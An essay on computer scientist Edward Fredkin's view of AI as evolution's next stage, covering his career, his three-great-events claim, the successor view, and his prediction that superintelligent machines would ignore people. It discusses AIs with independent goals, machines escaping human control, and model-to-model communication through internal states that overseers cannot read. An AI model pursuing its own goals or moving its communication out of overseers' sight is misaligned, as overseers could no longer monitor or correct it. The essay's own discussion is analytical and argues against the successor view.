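# Edward Fredkin's view of artificial intelligence as evolution's next stage

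## Who Fredkin was and where his remarks were recorded

Edward Fredkin (1934–2023) was an American computer scientist who taught for many years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and regarded artificial intelligence as the next stage of evolution. He claimed that the appearance of artificial intelligence was as important as the creation of the universe and the appearance of life. He also claimed that machines far more intelligent than humans would have little interest in people and little to say to them.

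Fredkin's lasting inventions concern data storage and the design of logic circuits, and his great ambition was a theory of physics in which the universe is a computer. Artificial intelligence was never his main work. He published little but talked a great deal, so much of what survives of his opinions about intelligent machines was recorded by interviewers, journalists or friends.

### Career

Fredkin was born in Los Angeles in 1934, according to Hagar (2016), a scholarly study of his physics. The Computer History Museum's *Ed Fredkin*, a short biographical page, gives 1937, but that cannot be right. The same page says he was 19 when he left college, which was in 1954. He was 88 when he died in June 2023, according to *Edward Fredkin, MIT professor and Project MAC luminary, dies at 88*, an obituary from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. Both ages fit a birth year of 1934.

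His parents were Russian immigrants. In *Oral History of Ed Fredkin*, an interview for the same museum, Fredkin told Gardner Hendrie (2006) that his father had lost a successful business in the crash of 1929 and that the family moved house when it could not pay the rent. He also said that when he left the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), its staff told him his school grades were the worst it had ever accepted. He did no homework there either, and he left in the middle of his second year, in his words, "prior to being thrown out". The only account of his open-book physics final is his own, given half a century later. He said he had attended half the classes and none of the laboratory sessions, learned the half he had missed from the textbook during the examination, and came top.

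Stephen Wolfram reconstructs the rest of Fredkin's career in *Programmer of the Universe*, drawing on archives and forty years' acquaintance. Fredkin joined the Air Force and had qualified as a fighter pilot by the summer of 1955, but asthma grounded him. In 1956 the Air Force sent him to Lincoln Laboratory, then part of MIT, to help test SAGE, a network of radars and computers for directing fighters against Soviet bombers. The test was delayed by a year, which he spent learning to program, when perhaps a few hundred people in the world knew how. After leaving the Air Force in 1958, he stayed at the laboratory with the title of administrative assistant, the best available to someone without a degree.

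The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider then brought him to Bolt Beranek and Newman, an acoustics firm that was moving into computing. In 1960 Fredkin published his paper on the trie, a tree structure that stores words letter by letter and that programmers still use to search text. He also found a practical way to run time-sharing on a small new computer, the PDP-1. Time-sharing lets many people use one machine at once. The processor runs each user's program for a few thousandths of a second before switching to the next. The idea had come from John McCarthy. He and Marvin Minsky, two of the founders of artificial intelligence, became consultants to the firm and lifelong friends of Fredkin's.

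In 1961 or 1962 (accounts differ), Fredkin started his own company, Information International, which built machines for reading film into computers. The machines first read records of ocean currents, then radar film for the military. Fredkin also hoped to build computers, and hired Ben Gurley, the designer of the PDP-1, apparently for that purpose. In November 1963, an engineer from Gurley's former employer shot Gurley dead at his home. Fredkin called it the greatest tragedy of his life. The company kept making film readers and sold shares to the public in January 1969, which made Fredkin worth more than ten million dollars on paper. The following year he bought an island in the Caribbean, partly as a refuge from nuclear war.

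By then he was at MIT, which had hired him in 1968 as a visiting professor and soon afterwards made him a full professor with tenure. He was 34, according to the *New York Times* obituary excerpted in Tsai's *Edward Fredkin, RIP* (2023), and he had no degree of any kind. Students had liked his course on problem solving, Wolfram writes, and the department needed professors to manage the government grants then flowing into computing. From 1971 to 1974 he directed Project MAC, the MIT programme in time-sharing, operating systems and artificial intelligence that the Defense Department's research agency had funded since 1963.

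Fredkin spent September 1974 to May 1975 at Caltech, where he had agreed to teach the physicist Richard Feynman computing in exchange for learning physics from him. Back at MIT, he taught a course called Digital Physics, on his theory that the physical world consists of bits updated by one simple rule. The theory required a kind of computing that never discards information, and while working on that problem he invented the Fredkin gate. This logic element takes in three bits and swaps two of them if the third is a 1, so anyone who has the output can work out the input. In 1986 he exchanged his tenured post at MIT for an adjunct one, apparently without realising that he would lose tenure, and the department let him go. Boston University then hired him as a professor of physics, and he later taught at Carnegie Mellon.

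The Computer History Museum describes Fredkin as a recognised authority on artificial intelligence. Wolfram, who went through his papers, judges that Fredkin was not very central to the intellectual work around Project MAC. The inventory supports that judgment. It includes a tune-generating box he designed with Minsky in 1970, some ideas for chess hardware, and a prize for computer chess, but no major program. Still, he was exceptionally well placed to observe the field. He knew the founders from the late 1950s, ran the organisation that paid for much of their work, and could see what their programs did and failed to do.

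### Artificial intelligence in the 1970s

The name "artificial intelligence" dates from a 1956 conference that McCarthy helped to organise. Two decades later it meant the attempt to write programs for tasks that take intelligence in people, such as playing chess, proving theorems, doing algebra or understanding a sentence of English. Each successful program could do only the narrow task it was written for. Arthur Samuel had set two IBM computers to play checkers against each other until they improved; according to Time's *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, one of them beat Samuel and then a champion who had not lost to a human being in eight years. MIT's chess program played well in tactical exchanges but poorly in slow, balanced positions. Minsky's students had taught computers symbolic integration, work that led to MACSYMA, an algebra system good enough for physicists to rely on. ELIZA,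 by Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, played a psychotherapist. In one exchange reprinted in Time's *The Mind in the Machine*, a patient tells the program that it resembles the patient's father, and the program asks what the resemblance is. It did this by matching patterns of words and turning them into questions, with no knowledge of fathers. Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977) cautiously held that thinking machines are possible in principle, which does not imply that any with human abilities exist or soon will.

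Researchers talked more boldly among themselves. In March 1975 Caltech held a workshop on robots that reason, and its magazine printed two of the talks as Caltech's *Speaking . . . Robotics*. One speaker, L. Stephen Coles of the Stanford Research Institute, ranked the coming intelligent robot with the revolutions of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, each of which had taken away part of humanity's claim to be unique. He estimated that a computer able to converse in a respectable subset of natural language was 50 to 100 years away. Fredkin was therefore not alone in making grand comparisons, though his went further than Coles's.

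In the other talk, Fredkin himself described a household robot he wanted. It would vacuum and wash floors after its owner had led it round the room by a handle, and it would patrol at night for fires and burst pipes. If it met a burglar, it should crouch in a dark corner and bark. He thought a useful one could be built "almost immediately", that a million households would pay $25,000 for it, and that the market over thirty years would pass a trillion dollars. He was badly wrong about the pace, since robots that vacuum floors did not reach homes in any number until the 2000s. Because he gave figures and dates in this talk, it is a useful check on the grander remarks he made in the same decade.

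### The surviving record

Fredkin was already describing artificial intelligence as a stage of evolution in November 1963, before he was thirty, in a long technical survey of time-sharing for the trade magazine Computers and Automation. Near the end of the survey, he turned to what he called the far future. He wrote that, assuming artificial intelligence will come about, it is reasonable to consider it "a next step in the evolutionary process". He said people will look primitive beside what comes after them, just as the first creature to crawl out of the ocean looks primitive beside a sabre-toothed tiger. He cited the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, who had tried to guess what species would evolve from mankind and had settled on artificial intelligence.

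Fredkin also wrote there that human intellectual skills would be of little use for solving problems once artificial intelligence was ascendant. He hoped that before then there would be a period when people and computers worked as a close team, an idea he took from Licklider, and when people might be more creative than ever before. He sounds eager, but a little regretful that people had used so little of their capacity so far.

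Fredkin's later views reached a wide readership through *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of artificial intelligence by the American writer Pamela McCorduck. She based it on interviews with the people who had created the field, including Minsky, McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and Fredkin is one of those she quotes. Because she was writing a narrative, his words appear in the order and at the length that suited her chapter.

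The main items, with the form in which each one preserves him, are these:

- November 1963: the article in Computers and Automation, in his own prose.
- March 1975: the Caltech talk on household robots, a magazine's excerpt from a speech.
- 1979: McCorduck's *Machines Who Think*, an author's selection from interviews.
- March 1982: an interview for *Horizon*, the BBC's television science series, in his own voice but as the programme's editors cut it.
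- April 1988: a profile by the journalist Robert Wright in *The Atlantic*, a journalist's selection with his own commentary around it.
- July 5, 2006: the oral history with Hendrie, a transcript of 46 pages with the questions left in.
- 2014: many hours of recorded conversation with Wolfram, who prints passages from them in his essay.

A transcript is the better guide to what Fredkin said on a given day, because it shows what prompted an answer and how far he qualified it, but he may still have misremembered. In the mid-1990s Fredkin told Wolfram, convincingly and in some detail, that he had run a cellular automaton on a computer in 1961. A cellular automaton, an idea central to Fredkin's physics, is a grid of cells that all change state at each step, each by the same rule applied to its neighbourhood. Wolfram included the date in the historical notes of a book. After Fredkin's death, he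 found a 1969 typescript in the archives in which Fredkin was still working out the concept under another name, with no sign that he had tried it on a computer. Wolfram now thinks the 1961 date is almost certainly wrong.

Many people assumed that Fredkin was the model for Professor Falken, the recluse in the 1983 film *WarGames* who also lives on an island, but one of the screenwriters told Wolfram that the model was Stephen Hawking.

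A dated document from the time is therefore better evidence of when Fredkin held a view than anything he recalled later. One such document, from 1963, discusses the evolutionary idea in his own words.

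## Artificial intelligence as the third great event

By 1982 Fredkin had extended the evolutionary idea of his 1963 article into a short history of the universe with three great events: the creation of the universe, the appearance of life, and the appearance of artificial intelligence. At least two versions of this list exist in his own words, and they differ on how the events compare.

### Two versions of the claim

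The more firmly dated version is in the BBC's *Scientist, Edward Fredkin on historic significance of AI; 1982* (1982), a clip of just under a minute from his *Horizon* interview. In it, Fredkin says that the creation of the universe is "obviously the biggest and most important event". He describes life as an "almost magical organising principle" and counts it as another major event. Artificial intelligence is the third, and he thinks it is "equal in importance". He calls it "a kind-of life", very different from the existing kind, with possibilities for intellectual achievement that people can hardly imagine.

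The other version reached print through the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who opened a June 1995 lecture with a long quotation from Fredkin about "three events of equal importance" (Kurzweil, 2001, *Turing's Prophecy*). Fredkin calls the creation of the universe only "a fairly important event", presumably as a joke. He describes life as an organising principle that someone who did not understand enough might think thermodynamically impossible. Artificial intelligence comes last, and the quotation gives no reason for including it.

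If the creation of the universe is the most important event of all, artificial intelligence cannot equal it. The BBC wording therefore makes sense only if Fredkin meant that artificial intelligence is as important as life, and that creation is more important than both. Kurzweil's wording makes all three equally important. The difference matters because Fredkin argued for the comparison with life, but neither version contains an argument for the comparison with creation.

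Kurzweil does not say where he found the quotation. Its six ellipses show that someone shortened it from a longer text or conversation. The last cut comes just before the mention of artificial intelligence and may have removed a reason. McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* is an obvious candidate for the source, since she interviewed Fredkin for it, but nothing in the lecture connects the quotation to her book. The 1982 clip is better evidence of what Fredkin claimed because it is dated and records him speaking.

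### The comparison with life

The remark about thermodynamics refers to the second law, under which the total entropy (roughly, disorder) of an isolated system does not decrease. A living cell is extremely orderly, and it makes more cells as orderly as itself. Someone who knew the law but had never seen an organism might well conclude that organisms could not exist.

That conclusion would be wrong, because the Earth is not isolated. It receives sunlight from the Sun's surface, which is at about 5,800 kelvin, and radiates the same amount of energy into space at an average of about 255 kelvin. Radiation's entropy is proportional to its energy divided by its temperature, so the outgoing heat carries more than twenty times as much entropy as the incoming sunlight. Living things use a small part of that difference to build their order. Fredkin's proviso about not understanding enough suggests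 that he knew this. He was saying that life is surprising and would have been hard to predict from physics alone.

The subject evidently interested Fredkin, or at least Wright (1988), who wrote about him in the first part of *Three Scientists and Their Gods*. The themes Wright lists for the book include the reconciliation of life with the second law of thermodynamics and the role of information throughout evolution.

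Fredkin never set the argument out in steps, but it seems to rest on the idea that an event is great when it brings in a new way for matter to organise itself. Stars and crystals form wherever conditions allow, each much as the last one did. Life stores instructions, copies them and accumulates changes, which is how it became as diverse as he says it is. Artificial intelligence would be another such way and so belong beside life, because a designed mind need not grow from a cell or rely on an inherited brain.

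An obvious problem with Fredkin's list is that it leaves out the human mind. Nervous systems, language and writing all appeared between the first cells and the first computers, and each organised information in a new way. If the criterion is intellectual achievement, the third event seems to be human intelligence, with artificial intelligence as one of its results.

Fredkin could have answered by pointing to speed. In *Machines Who Think* he predicts that once artificial intelligences start getting smart, they will cover in hours what took people and their society tens of thousands of years. Human culture changes quickly, but the brain that produces it has changed little in that time, whereas a machine able to redesign itself could improve the mechanism that does its thinking. This answer is fair if the prediction is right, but the ranking depends heavily on prediction. In 1982 existing programs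 could do only narrow tasks, so Fredkin was comparing two past events with one whose importance lay almost entirely in the future.

The physicist Freeman Dyson, whose ideas Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?* summarises, envisioned intelligence spreading through the entire universe and turning it into a cosmic mind. If that happened, Fredkin's comparison of artificial intelligence with the creation of the universe would no longer look absurd. Artificial intelligence could justify his comparison with life by having a much smaller effect, since life, as far as anyone knows, has transformed only one planet.

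Each of Fredkin's three events also corresponds to one of the three great philosophical questions he named in conversation with Robert Wright: what life is, what consciousness, thinking and memory are, and how the universe works. This may be why his list includes thinking but not language. His physics makes the argument harder, however. *Epistemological Aspects of Edward Fredkin’s Digital Cosmology* (Synytsia, 2026) quotes one of his laws, which allows no change except what a digital informational process causes. If everything is already computation, then life and artificial intelligence can be new only in what the computation builds.

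At the 1975 workshop at Caltech, L. Stephen Coles compared the robot with Copernicus, Darwin and Freud in terms of its effect on people's opinion of themselves. He thought self-awareness was one of the last things humans could claim as theirs alone, and that a robot that used the word "I" correctly, in pursuit of its own objectives, would take that away too. Fredkin's list, by contrast, doesn't refer to human pride. None of its three events is about people, who appear only as the unnamed makers of the third.

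### What "evolution" can mean

The usual summary of Fredkin's view is that artificial intelligence is the next step in evolution. This is close to what he wrote in 1963, though he more cautiously called AI "a next step". It is less clear what he meant by evolution.

In biology, a population evolves by natural selection if its members differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents in those differences (heredity), and some of the differences lead to more offspring than others (selection). The favourable differences then become more common with each generation, and nobody has to intend the result.

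Machines have a kind of heredity, since engineers build each computer or program on earlier ones and can copy software exactly. Machines do not copy themselves, but that alone would not rule out evolution, because viruses evolve even though they need a cell's machinery to reproduce. A bigger difference is that animals do not inherit through their genes what their parents learned. The household robot in Fredkin's 1975 talk would learn from its owner, and a manufacturer could then copy one robot's skill into a million others.

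Fredkin already thought of machines as rather like animals. In the same talk, he said that everything that moves ought to have something in it that thinks. He explained that trees can do without thinking because they move so slowly, but that even insects and worms think a little. He also expected machines to look after themselves, noticing when a bearing needed oil or a part needed replacing. Such a machine would maintain itself as living things do, but its spare parts would still come from a factory.

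Variation among machines is plentiful, but engineers usually change a design because they expect the change to help, whereas mutations occur whether or not they would help the organism. This difference does not rule out natural selection among machines, because selection does not require variation to be blind. But it means that the designer's foresight explains much of why a machine is good at its job, and the elimination of bad designs explains less.

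The comparison is weakest on selection. Buyers and laboratories keep some designs and drop others, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed, so machines come to suit what people want from them. Natural selection in the full sense would begin only if machines controlled their own copying and competed for the means to do it. Designs that spread well would then prevail whether people liked them or not.

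Very simple programs have already evolved by natural selection. Turkle notes in *What Are We Thinking About* that researchers in artificial life use computational processes that replicate and evolve to redefine what counts as alive. Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built one such system, Tierra, in which short programs copied themselves inside a computer's memory, with occasional errors, and competed for space and processor time. Parasites that used other programs' copying instructions soon appeared. Tierra met every condition for natural selection, although nothing in it was intelligent. The programs that Fredkin's colleagues called intelligent met those conditions only when people did the copying and choosing.

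Fredkin most likely meant a sequence of stages, each of which grows out of the one before and surpasses it. His list begins with the creation of the universe, which inherited nothing. In his 1963 image of the sea creature and the sabre-toothed tiger, he assumes that some animals are higher than others. Biologists do not think of evolution that way. Sabre-toothed tigers are extinct, while bacteria, which are far older than either animal, are everywhere. A "next step" in the biological sense might live alongside its predecessors for a very long time or die out before them.

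The word "evolution" also makes the outcome sound inevitable. The science writer M. Mitchell Waldrop, quoted at length in Kurzweil's *Our Concept of Ourselves*, objected that technology does not unfold according to a genetic code and that it embodies human values and choices. Waldrop is right that calling something evolution does not make it unavoidable, but Fredkin also had an economic reason, independent of evolution, for thinking that nobody could prevent artificial intelligence. He told McCorduck that a five-dollar machine of the day was better than one that had cost five million dollars twenty years earlier, which means the price had halved every year. Kurzweil's lecture gives a smaller figure for computer memory, a fall of about 16,000 to one over the twenty years to 1995, or a halving every seventeen months. At either rate, powerful computers soon become too cheap and too common for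 anyone to control who uses them.

### The intellectual steam hammer

Most of the passage that Kurzweil quotes is about how people should feel. Fredkin says that he likes humans and is glad to be one, and that it does not make him feel bad that machines dig ditches better and cranes lift more. He brings up John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam-powered drill. He says that there were once people whose whole life was physical work, and "Now we're up against the intellectual steam hammer". In his view, intellectuals are threatened but need not be, because the idea that people have to be the best in the universe is far-fetched, and they are certainly not the best physically.

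This is sound as an argument about pride. Almost everyone already knows people cleverer than themselves and lives with it. If a person's worth depended on being the best, few people would have any. Machines that think better than the best human thinkers would put those thinkers in the same position as everyone else.

People can also protect their pride by deciding that a contest they lost never mattered. Kurzweil predicted around 1990 that a computer would beat every human chess player within one or two decades, and that people would then have to think more of computers, less of themselves or less of chess. He expected them to think less of chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but millions of people went on playing and watching chess, which fits Fredkin's attitude better than Kurzweil's forecast. Kurzweil also saw that the excuse would become less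 convincing as machines took on medical diagnosis, teaching and drug design. He thought people might end up valuing being human for its own sake, as Fredkin, who was simply glad to be human, already did.

The legend of John Henry is an odd source of comfort, though. In the usual telling, he wins the race but dies of the effort, and the railways go on to use the drill. A labourer who lost his job to a machine had more to worry about than being surpassed. Fredkin's argument doesn't help people whose income depends on a skill that a machine can supply more cheaply.

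A more serious weakness concerns control. A crane lifts more than its operator can, but the operator decides what it lifts and where to put it down. People have always managed animals and machines stronger than themselves by being more intelligent. They kept that advantage when machines overtook them in strength, but they would lose it if machines also became more intelligent.

Greater intelligence does not always bring power. Deep Blue's victory gave it no power over anybody, and people clearly remain in charge when a machine surpasses them at one intellectual task. The cleverest people do not usually run governments either, but they are few, they need other people's cooperation, and they are not enormously cleverer than everyone else. None of these limits need apply to a machine with general ability and the means to act. Fredkin understood this, since he told McCorduck that it would be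 very hard to keep a machine a million times smarter than its owner as a slave. He used the steam hammer comparison to answer wounded vanity, and it should not be judged as a theory of safety.

### Whether a successor would be welcome

Some people now go further than Fredkin and hold that it would be acceptable, or even good, for artificial minds to replace humanity, a position known as the successor view. A leading advocate is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn by trial and error. Sutton has argued in public talks that people should expect succession and prepare for it without fear. Like Fredkin, he places the change in a history of the universe, as the point at which designed things take over from things that replicate.

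The case for the view starts from how parents regard their children. They do not usually think it a tragedy that their children will outlive them and understand more than they did. They hope that knowledge, kindness or the ability to enjoy the world will last, and none of these obviously requires a body made of cells. If artificial minds had more of these qualities than people do, objecting to them because they were not human would look like prejudice. Dyson's conviction, reported in Scientific American, that no universe with intelligence is pointless adds a further premise. If so, a universe full of machine minds would have a point even if no human beings were left in it.

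Much of this is a persuasive reason to care about artificial minds, but a much weaker reason to let them replace anyone. Children grow up among their parents and learn from them, and parents who are happy for their children to outlive them do not agree to let the children push them out early. The interests of the people alive when the machines arrived would still count, however excellent the machines were, just as being brilliant does not give a tenant the right to someone else's house. If more good minds make the world better, having both humans and machines would be better than having machines alone.

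The case also assumes that the successors would have experiences. A machine could solve every problem in mathematics without enjoying or suffering anything, and in a universe with only such machines, nothing might go well or badly for anyone. Even conscious machines might use their intelligence for worthless or cruel ends. If succession is inevitable, that is a reason to prepare for it but not to hasten it, just as few people think the inevitability of death is a reason to hasten death.

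Like the advocates, Fredkin expected machines to surpass people, doubted that anyone could stop it, and saw no reason why humans should have to be the best. But he does not call the third event good in either version of his list, and an important event can be a disaster, as the asteroid impact was for the dinosaurs. He also does not say that people ought to make way. He told McCorduck that the sensible aim was to make the future more secure for human beings, which suggests he would not have been content to see them replaced. McCorduck (2019) recalled in *This Could Be Important* that more than forty years earlier he had expected mature artificial intelligences to find humans dull and perhaps keep them as pets, so even this unflattering future still included people.

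## Why machines would lose interest in people

Fredkin expected intelligent machines to have little interest in people and little to say to them, because the machines would think so much faster and about such different things. He did not expect them to hate people or compete with them. He described this view most vividly in a 1977 interview with the *New York Times* and in the interviews Pamela McCorduck used for *Machines Who Think*.

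### Sam and George

In McCorduck's book, Fredkin imagines two artificial intelligences called Sam and George. When they want to talk, he guesses, they will get right next to each other so they can exchange as much information per second as possible. A person walks up, knocks on Sam and asks what they are talking about. Between the knock and the end of the question, Sam has probably said more to George than all the people who ever lived have said. Sam answers, "Things in general", because he has no way of telling the person anything more exact.

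Fredkin suspected that machines and humans would communicate very little, though he allowed that the machines might condescend to discuss something that interested people.

Fredkin used the same image in the 1977 interview. *Edward Fredkin, Scientist Who Saw the Universe as One Big Computer, Dies!*, Picciano's excerpt of the newspaper's obituary, includes parts of that interview. Fredkin said that in the distant future people won't know what computers are doing, or why, and that two computers will say more in a second than everyone who ever lived. He said clearly intelligent machines would not be interested in "stealing our toys or dominating us", any more than in dominating chimpanzees or taking nuts from squirrels. He found this reassuring, although a machine could harm people without being interested in them.

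Sam replies at once and doesn't seem bored or unfriendly. His answer is vague only because a person could not understand a better one. The idea that machines would not care about people comes instead from the 1977 interview and from McCorduck's much later memory that Fredkin expected machines to find humans dull.

Fredkin never laid out his reasoning, but the remarks fit together as an argument:

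1. Machines will think and communicate far faster than people.
2. The subjects they discuss will pass beyond human understanding.
3. Conversation with people will then give them nothing they want.
4. So they will stop talking to people.

### How much two machines could say in a second

Anyone can check Fredkin's figure with a few assumptions. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. Psychologists who fitted students with recorders in the 2000s found that they spoke about 16,000 words a day. Suppose the average person talked at that rate for 30 years, which allows for the many who died as children. The total is then:

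117 billion × 16,000 × 365 × 30 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ words

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, because a reader can guess most letters from the ones before. At five bits a word, everything anyone has ever said comes to about 10²⁰ bits.

The sixth generation of Nvidia's NVLink is one of the fastest links between computer chips now on sale. Nvidia rates it at 3.6 terabytes a second for each processor, counting both directions, or about 2.9 × 10¹³ bits a second. Sending all human speech at that rate would take about 40 days. To send it in one second, Sam and George would need 3.5 million times that speed. The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even then it would take at least four days.

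Fredkin did say "the distant future", though, and the technology is now much closer to what he described. Xerox's experimental Ethernet, which connected computers within a building in the mid-1970s, carried about 3 million bits a second and would have needed about a million years. The comparison is rough because Ethernet covered much longer distances than a link between chips, but the best connection between two machines has become about ten million times faster in fifty years. Another improvement of that size would make Fredkin's figure true, though it may not happen.

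Philip Greenspun, a programmer who knew Fredkin at MIT, recalls in *Remembering Ed Fredkin* (2023) that the two argued about hardware in about 1980. According to Greenspun, Fredkin thought that a VAX 11/780 might be powerful enough for a full artificial intelligence if someone discovered the secret. The VAX was a $500,000 computer that executed about a million instructions a second and had 8 megabytes of memory. If every instruction had sent out 32 bits, the machine would have needed about 100,000 years to transmit as much as the human race has said. So either Fredkin imagined Sam and George as far more advanced than the VAX, or he never calculated how fast they would have to communicate.

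The argument does not depend on the number, which should not be taken literally. In one second, the Nvidia link could carry everything that about 33,000 people say in their lives, while a person says two or three words. If a difference in speed were enough to end conversation, one this large would surely be enough.

### Models that exchange internal states

Fredkin assumed that machines would not talk to each other in English. Until recently, the language models behind today's chatbots mostly did, with one model writing out its work as text and another reading it. In 2025, researchers published several ways for models to pass work to each other without writing it out.

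*Cache-to-Cache* (2025), by Tianyu Fu and colleagues, describes a way for one language model to pass information to another without writing a message. As a language model reads, it stores arrays of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a cache, which it uses when it writes. Fu and colleagues trained a small additional network to translate one model's cache into a form that a different model could use, and to merge the two caches. Both models read the same question, and the second answered it with help from the first one's cache. On multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science, this was about 3 to 5 per cent more accurate on average than letting the first model write a message to the second, and it took about half the time.

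Jiaru Zou and colleagues went further in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). They gave several copies of one model different jobs, such as planning a solution, criticising it and writing the final answer. The copies worked in arrays of numbers, each passing its whole cache to the next, and only the last one wrote any words. They needed no extra training. Across nine sets of problems in mathematics, science, common sense and programming, the system was up to 14.6 per cent more accurate than the methods it was compared with. It ran about four times as fast as a system whose members wrote to each other, and produced 70 to 84 per cent fewer tokens.

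These results support part of Fredkin's picture. Language made for people does slow machines down, and someone who intercepted one of these exchanges would see only numbers. But the models were only two to four times faster, not millions of times, and they were working on questions people had set. The last model in Zou's chain also reported the result in ordinary words, which Sam could not do.

The experiments also show that the number of bits exchanged is a poor measure of a conversation's content. One of the models Zou and colleagues used, Qwen3-8B, has 36 layers, and each layer stores 2,048 numbers for every token. At 16 bits a number, that is about 1.2 million bits per token. Specifying the token itself, from a vocabulary of about 152,000, takes only 17 bits. Passing the cache therefore moves about 70,000 times as much data as passing the text, yet the answers improve only modestly. Much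 of the cache must be repetition, or detail that the next model does not need. Two machines could exchange 10²⁰ bits in a second and still convey much less than humanity has.

### Speed and interest

The writer Sam Harris has argued that a machine that thinks a million times faster than people would have the equivalent of thousands of years to think while the humans were still settling into their chairs. Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (2016) replies that computers will certainly keep getting faster at moving numbers around according to rules, but questions whether this matters. It also objects that Harris treats intelligence as a single measure of everything that people and machines do.

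A machine's speed affects what it can achieve but doesn't determine what it wants. A person who began thinking a thousand times faster would find conversation painfully slow, but would still love the same people and worry about the same things, at least at first. Today's language models can read a novel in less time than a person takes to read a few pages, and this speed has not made them ignore people, whether or not anything interests them. They spend nearly all their time answering people because their developers trained them to.

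Fredkin's opinion of the VAX raises the same difficulty. If he was right that a VAX might be enough to run an artificial intelligence, the first one could have been slow. A reader of Greenspun's essay recalls sceptics arguing that if researchers lacked only speed, they should already have been able to build computers that were very intelligent but slow. The reader now thinks that the researchers did need the speed, along with enormous amounts of training data. But a slow artificial intelligence is conceivable, and Fredkin's argument does not explain why it would avoid people.

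Fredkin could also have argued from another of his predictions. He told McCorduck that artificial intelligences with independent goals would eventually appear whatever people did, though he allowed that there might be a way to postpone or even avoid this. Such a machine would not talk to people just because somebody had told it to. But it could still take an interest in them, just as most grown children choose their own goals and still keep in touch with their parents.

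In the 1977 interview, Fredkin also said that nobody has to understand everything about people to build a machine that thinks better than they do. "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly," he told the newspaper, in a passage reprinted by Greenspun. A mind built without copying the human one might well lack loneliness, affection and pleasure in gossip. Such a mind could be indifferent to people, though this doesn't show that it probably would be.

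In McCorduck's version of the comparison with flight, birds and aeroplanes do not work in exactly the same way but rely on the same physical principle. She thinks there may also be undiscovered laws of intelligence. If so, curiosity is a good candidate for a trait that different kinds of mind would share, because anything that learns does better if it explores. A curious machine might still lose interest in people, but probably only after studying them closely.

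### Subjects people could not follow

Sam's answer could be vague because he had said too much to repeat, or because he was using ideas that no human being could grasp. Fredkin's numbers concern only the amount said, which is not much of an obstacle to summarizing it. A historian can explain in one sentence what a war was about, although the people who fought it wrote millions of pages of letters and orders. The listener misses nearly all the detail but learns something true. A machine as clever as Sam should likewise be able to give a more informative answer than "Things in general".

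Something like this had just happened in mathematics. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Their proof required a computer to check nearly two thousand cases, which took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could have read through all of it. But mathematicians knew exactly what the computer was doing and why, because people had designed the method.

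It would be different if machines invented the ideas as well as doing the work. No one could explain a mortgage to a squirrel, however slowly and patiently they went about it, because a squirrel has no notion of a promise or of a date ten years away. If Sam's ideas stood that far above human ones, he really would have no way to tell anyone what he was talking about. (All of this assumes that a computer can understand something in the first place, which the physicist Roger Penrose denies.)

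Unlike squirrels, people can use old words to define new ones. A student who begins with counting can reach quantum mechanics after fifteen years of lessons, each building on the ones before. Nobody knows where this process stops. Some ideas may well require holding more in mind at once than any human brain can, and no series of lessons could teach them. But Fredkin's argument works only if nearly everything that machines discuss is like that. It seems more likely that some of their subjects would be beyond people, others would be hard but teachable, and many, such as the weather or the electricity supply, would be familiar.

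### What a conversation would cost

If Sam thinks a million times faster than a person, a one-minute conversation lasts as long for him as two years would for a person. Anyone would avoid conversations like that if they had to sit through them, but Sam could compose a reply in a few millionths of a second and do something else until the person finished the next sentence.

Fredkin had helped to make time-sharing work at Bolt Beranek and Newman, so he knew well that people at terminals type so slowly that the computer can serve other users in the gaps. One reader of Greenspun's essay says that a VAX could serve about 30 terminals. If a machine thought a million times faster than people do, it could hold a million conversations at once in the same way. About eight thousand such machines could talk with everyone on Earth all day. In Fredkin's own story, Sam keeps talking to George while the person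 is speaking, so the interruption barely delays Sam.

McCorduck thinks the 2013 film *Her* depicts the possibility Fredkin described. In it, artificial intelligences who have been companions to people become bored and leave, without rebelling or trying to conquer anyone. Near the end, one of them admits to the man who loves her that she is talking to 8,316 others at the same time. She plainly has attention to spare, but she leaves because her life among the other machines has become so much richer than her life with him.

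The best version of Fredkin's case is that people could easily spend a few seconds a day talking to ants, but don't because they would get nothing out of it. However, when an activity takes so little time, even a very slight wish to do it is enough. A machine would need a strong reason to keep talking to people if this took up a tenth of its time, but faint curiosity or an old habit would be enough if it took up a millionth. So Fredkin's conclusion follows only if machines find people almost completely uninteresting, not merely less interesting than other machines.

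### Chimpanzees, squirrels and pets

Fredkin's examples do not quite support this. Most people can go months without thinking about chimpanzees, but some researchers spend years studying them. Jane Goodall began watching the chimpanzees of Gombe, in Tanzania, in 1960, and other researchers are still following their descendants. In the 1970s, the psychologist Herbert Terrace and his group at Columbia University spent years teaching signs to a chimpanzee called Nim. People also study squirrels, including how they remember where they buried their nuts.

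Hardly anyone studies chimpanzees in order to converse with them. The longest recorded utterance of the chimpanzee Nim was a repetitive 16-sign request for an orange. Terrace concluded that Nim was mostly copying his teachers and had not learned to make sentences. The researchers wanted to know how the animal's mind worked, and they reported their findings to one another. Machines might take the same sort of interest in people. They could watch people closely, ask them questions and publish the results in a form that no person could read. Fredkin would then have been wrong that machines would lose interest in people, but right that machines would have little to say to them.

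People would also be better subjects than chimpanzees, because they can answer questions about their own lives and know things that nobody has written down. A machine would gain nothing from an answer it could already predict, but it would have to learn a great deal about billions of people before it could predict what they would say. Studying people would also include studying the machines' own origins, since humans built the first of them. Many people spend whole weekends researching their own origins, even when their ancestors were unremarkable.

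McCorduck recalled that Fredkin thought machines might keep people as pets, which is hard to reconcile with his view that they would lose interest in people. Pet owners talk to their animals every day out of affection, even though the animals can contribute little to the conversation. If Fredkin meant the remark seriously, he was making the much milder claim that machines would find people dull company but enjoy having them around.

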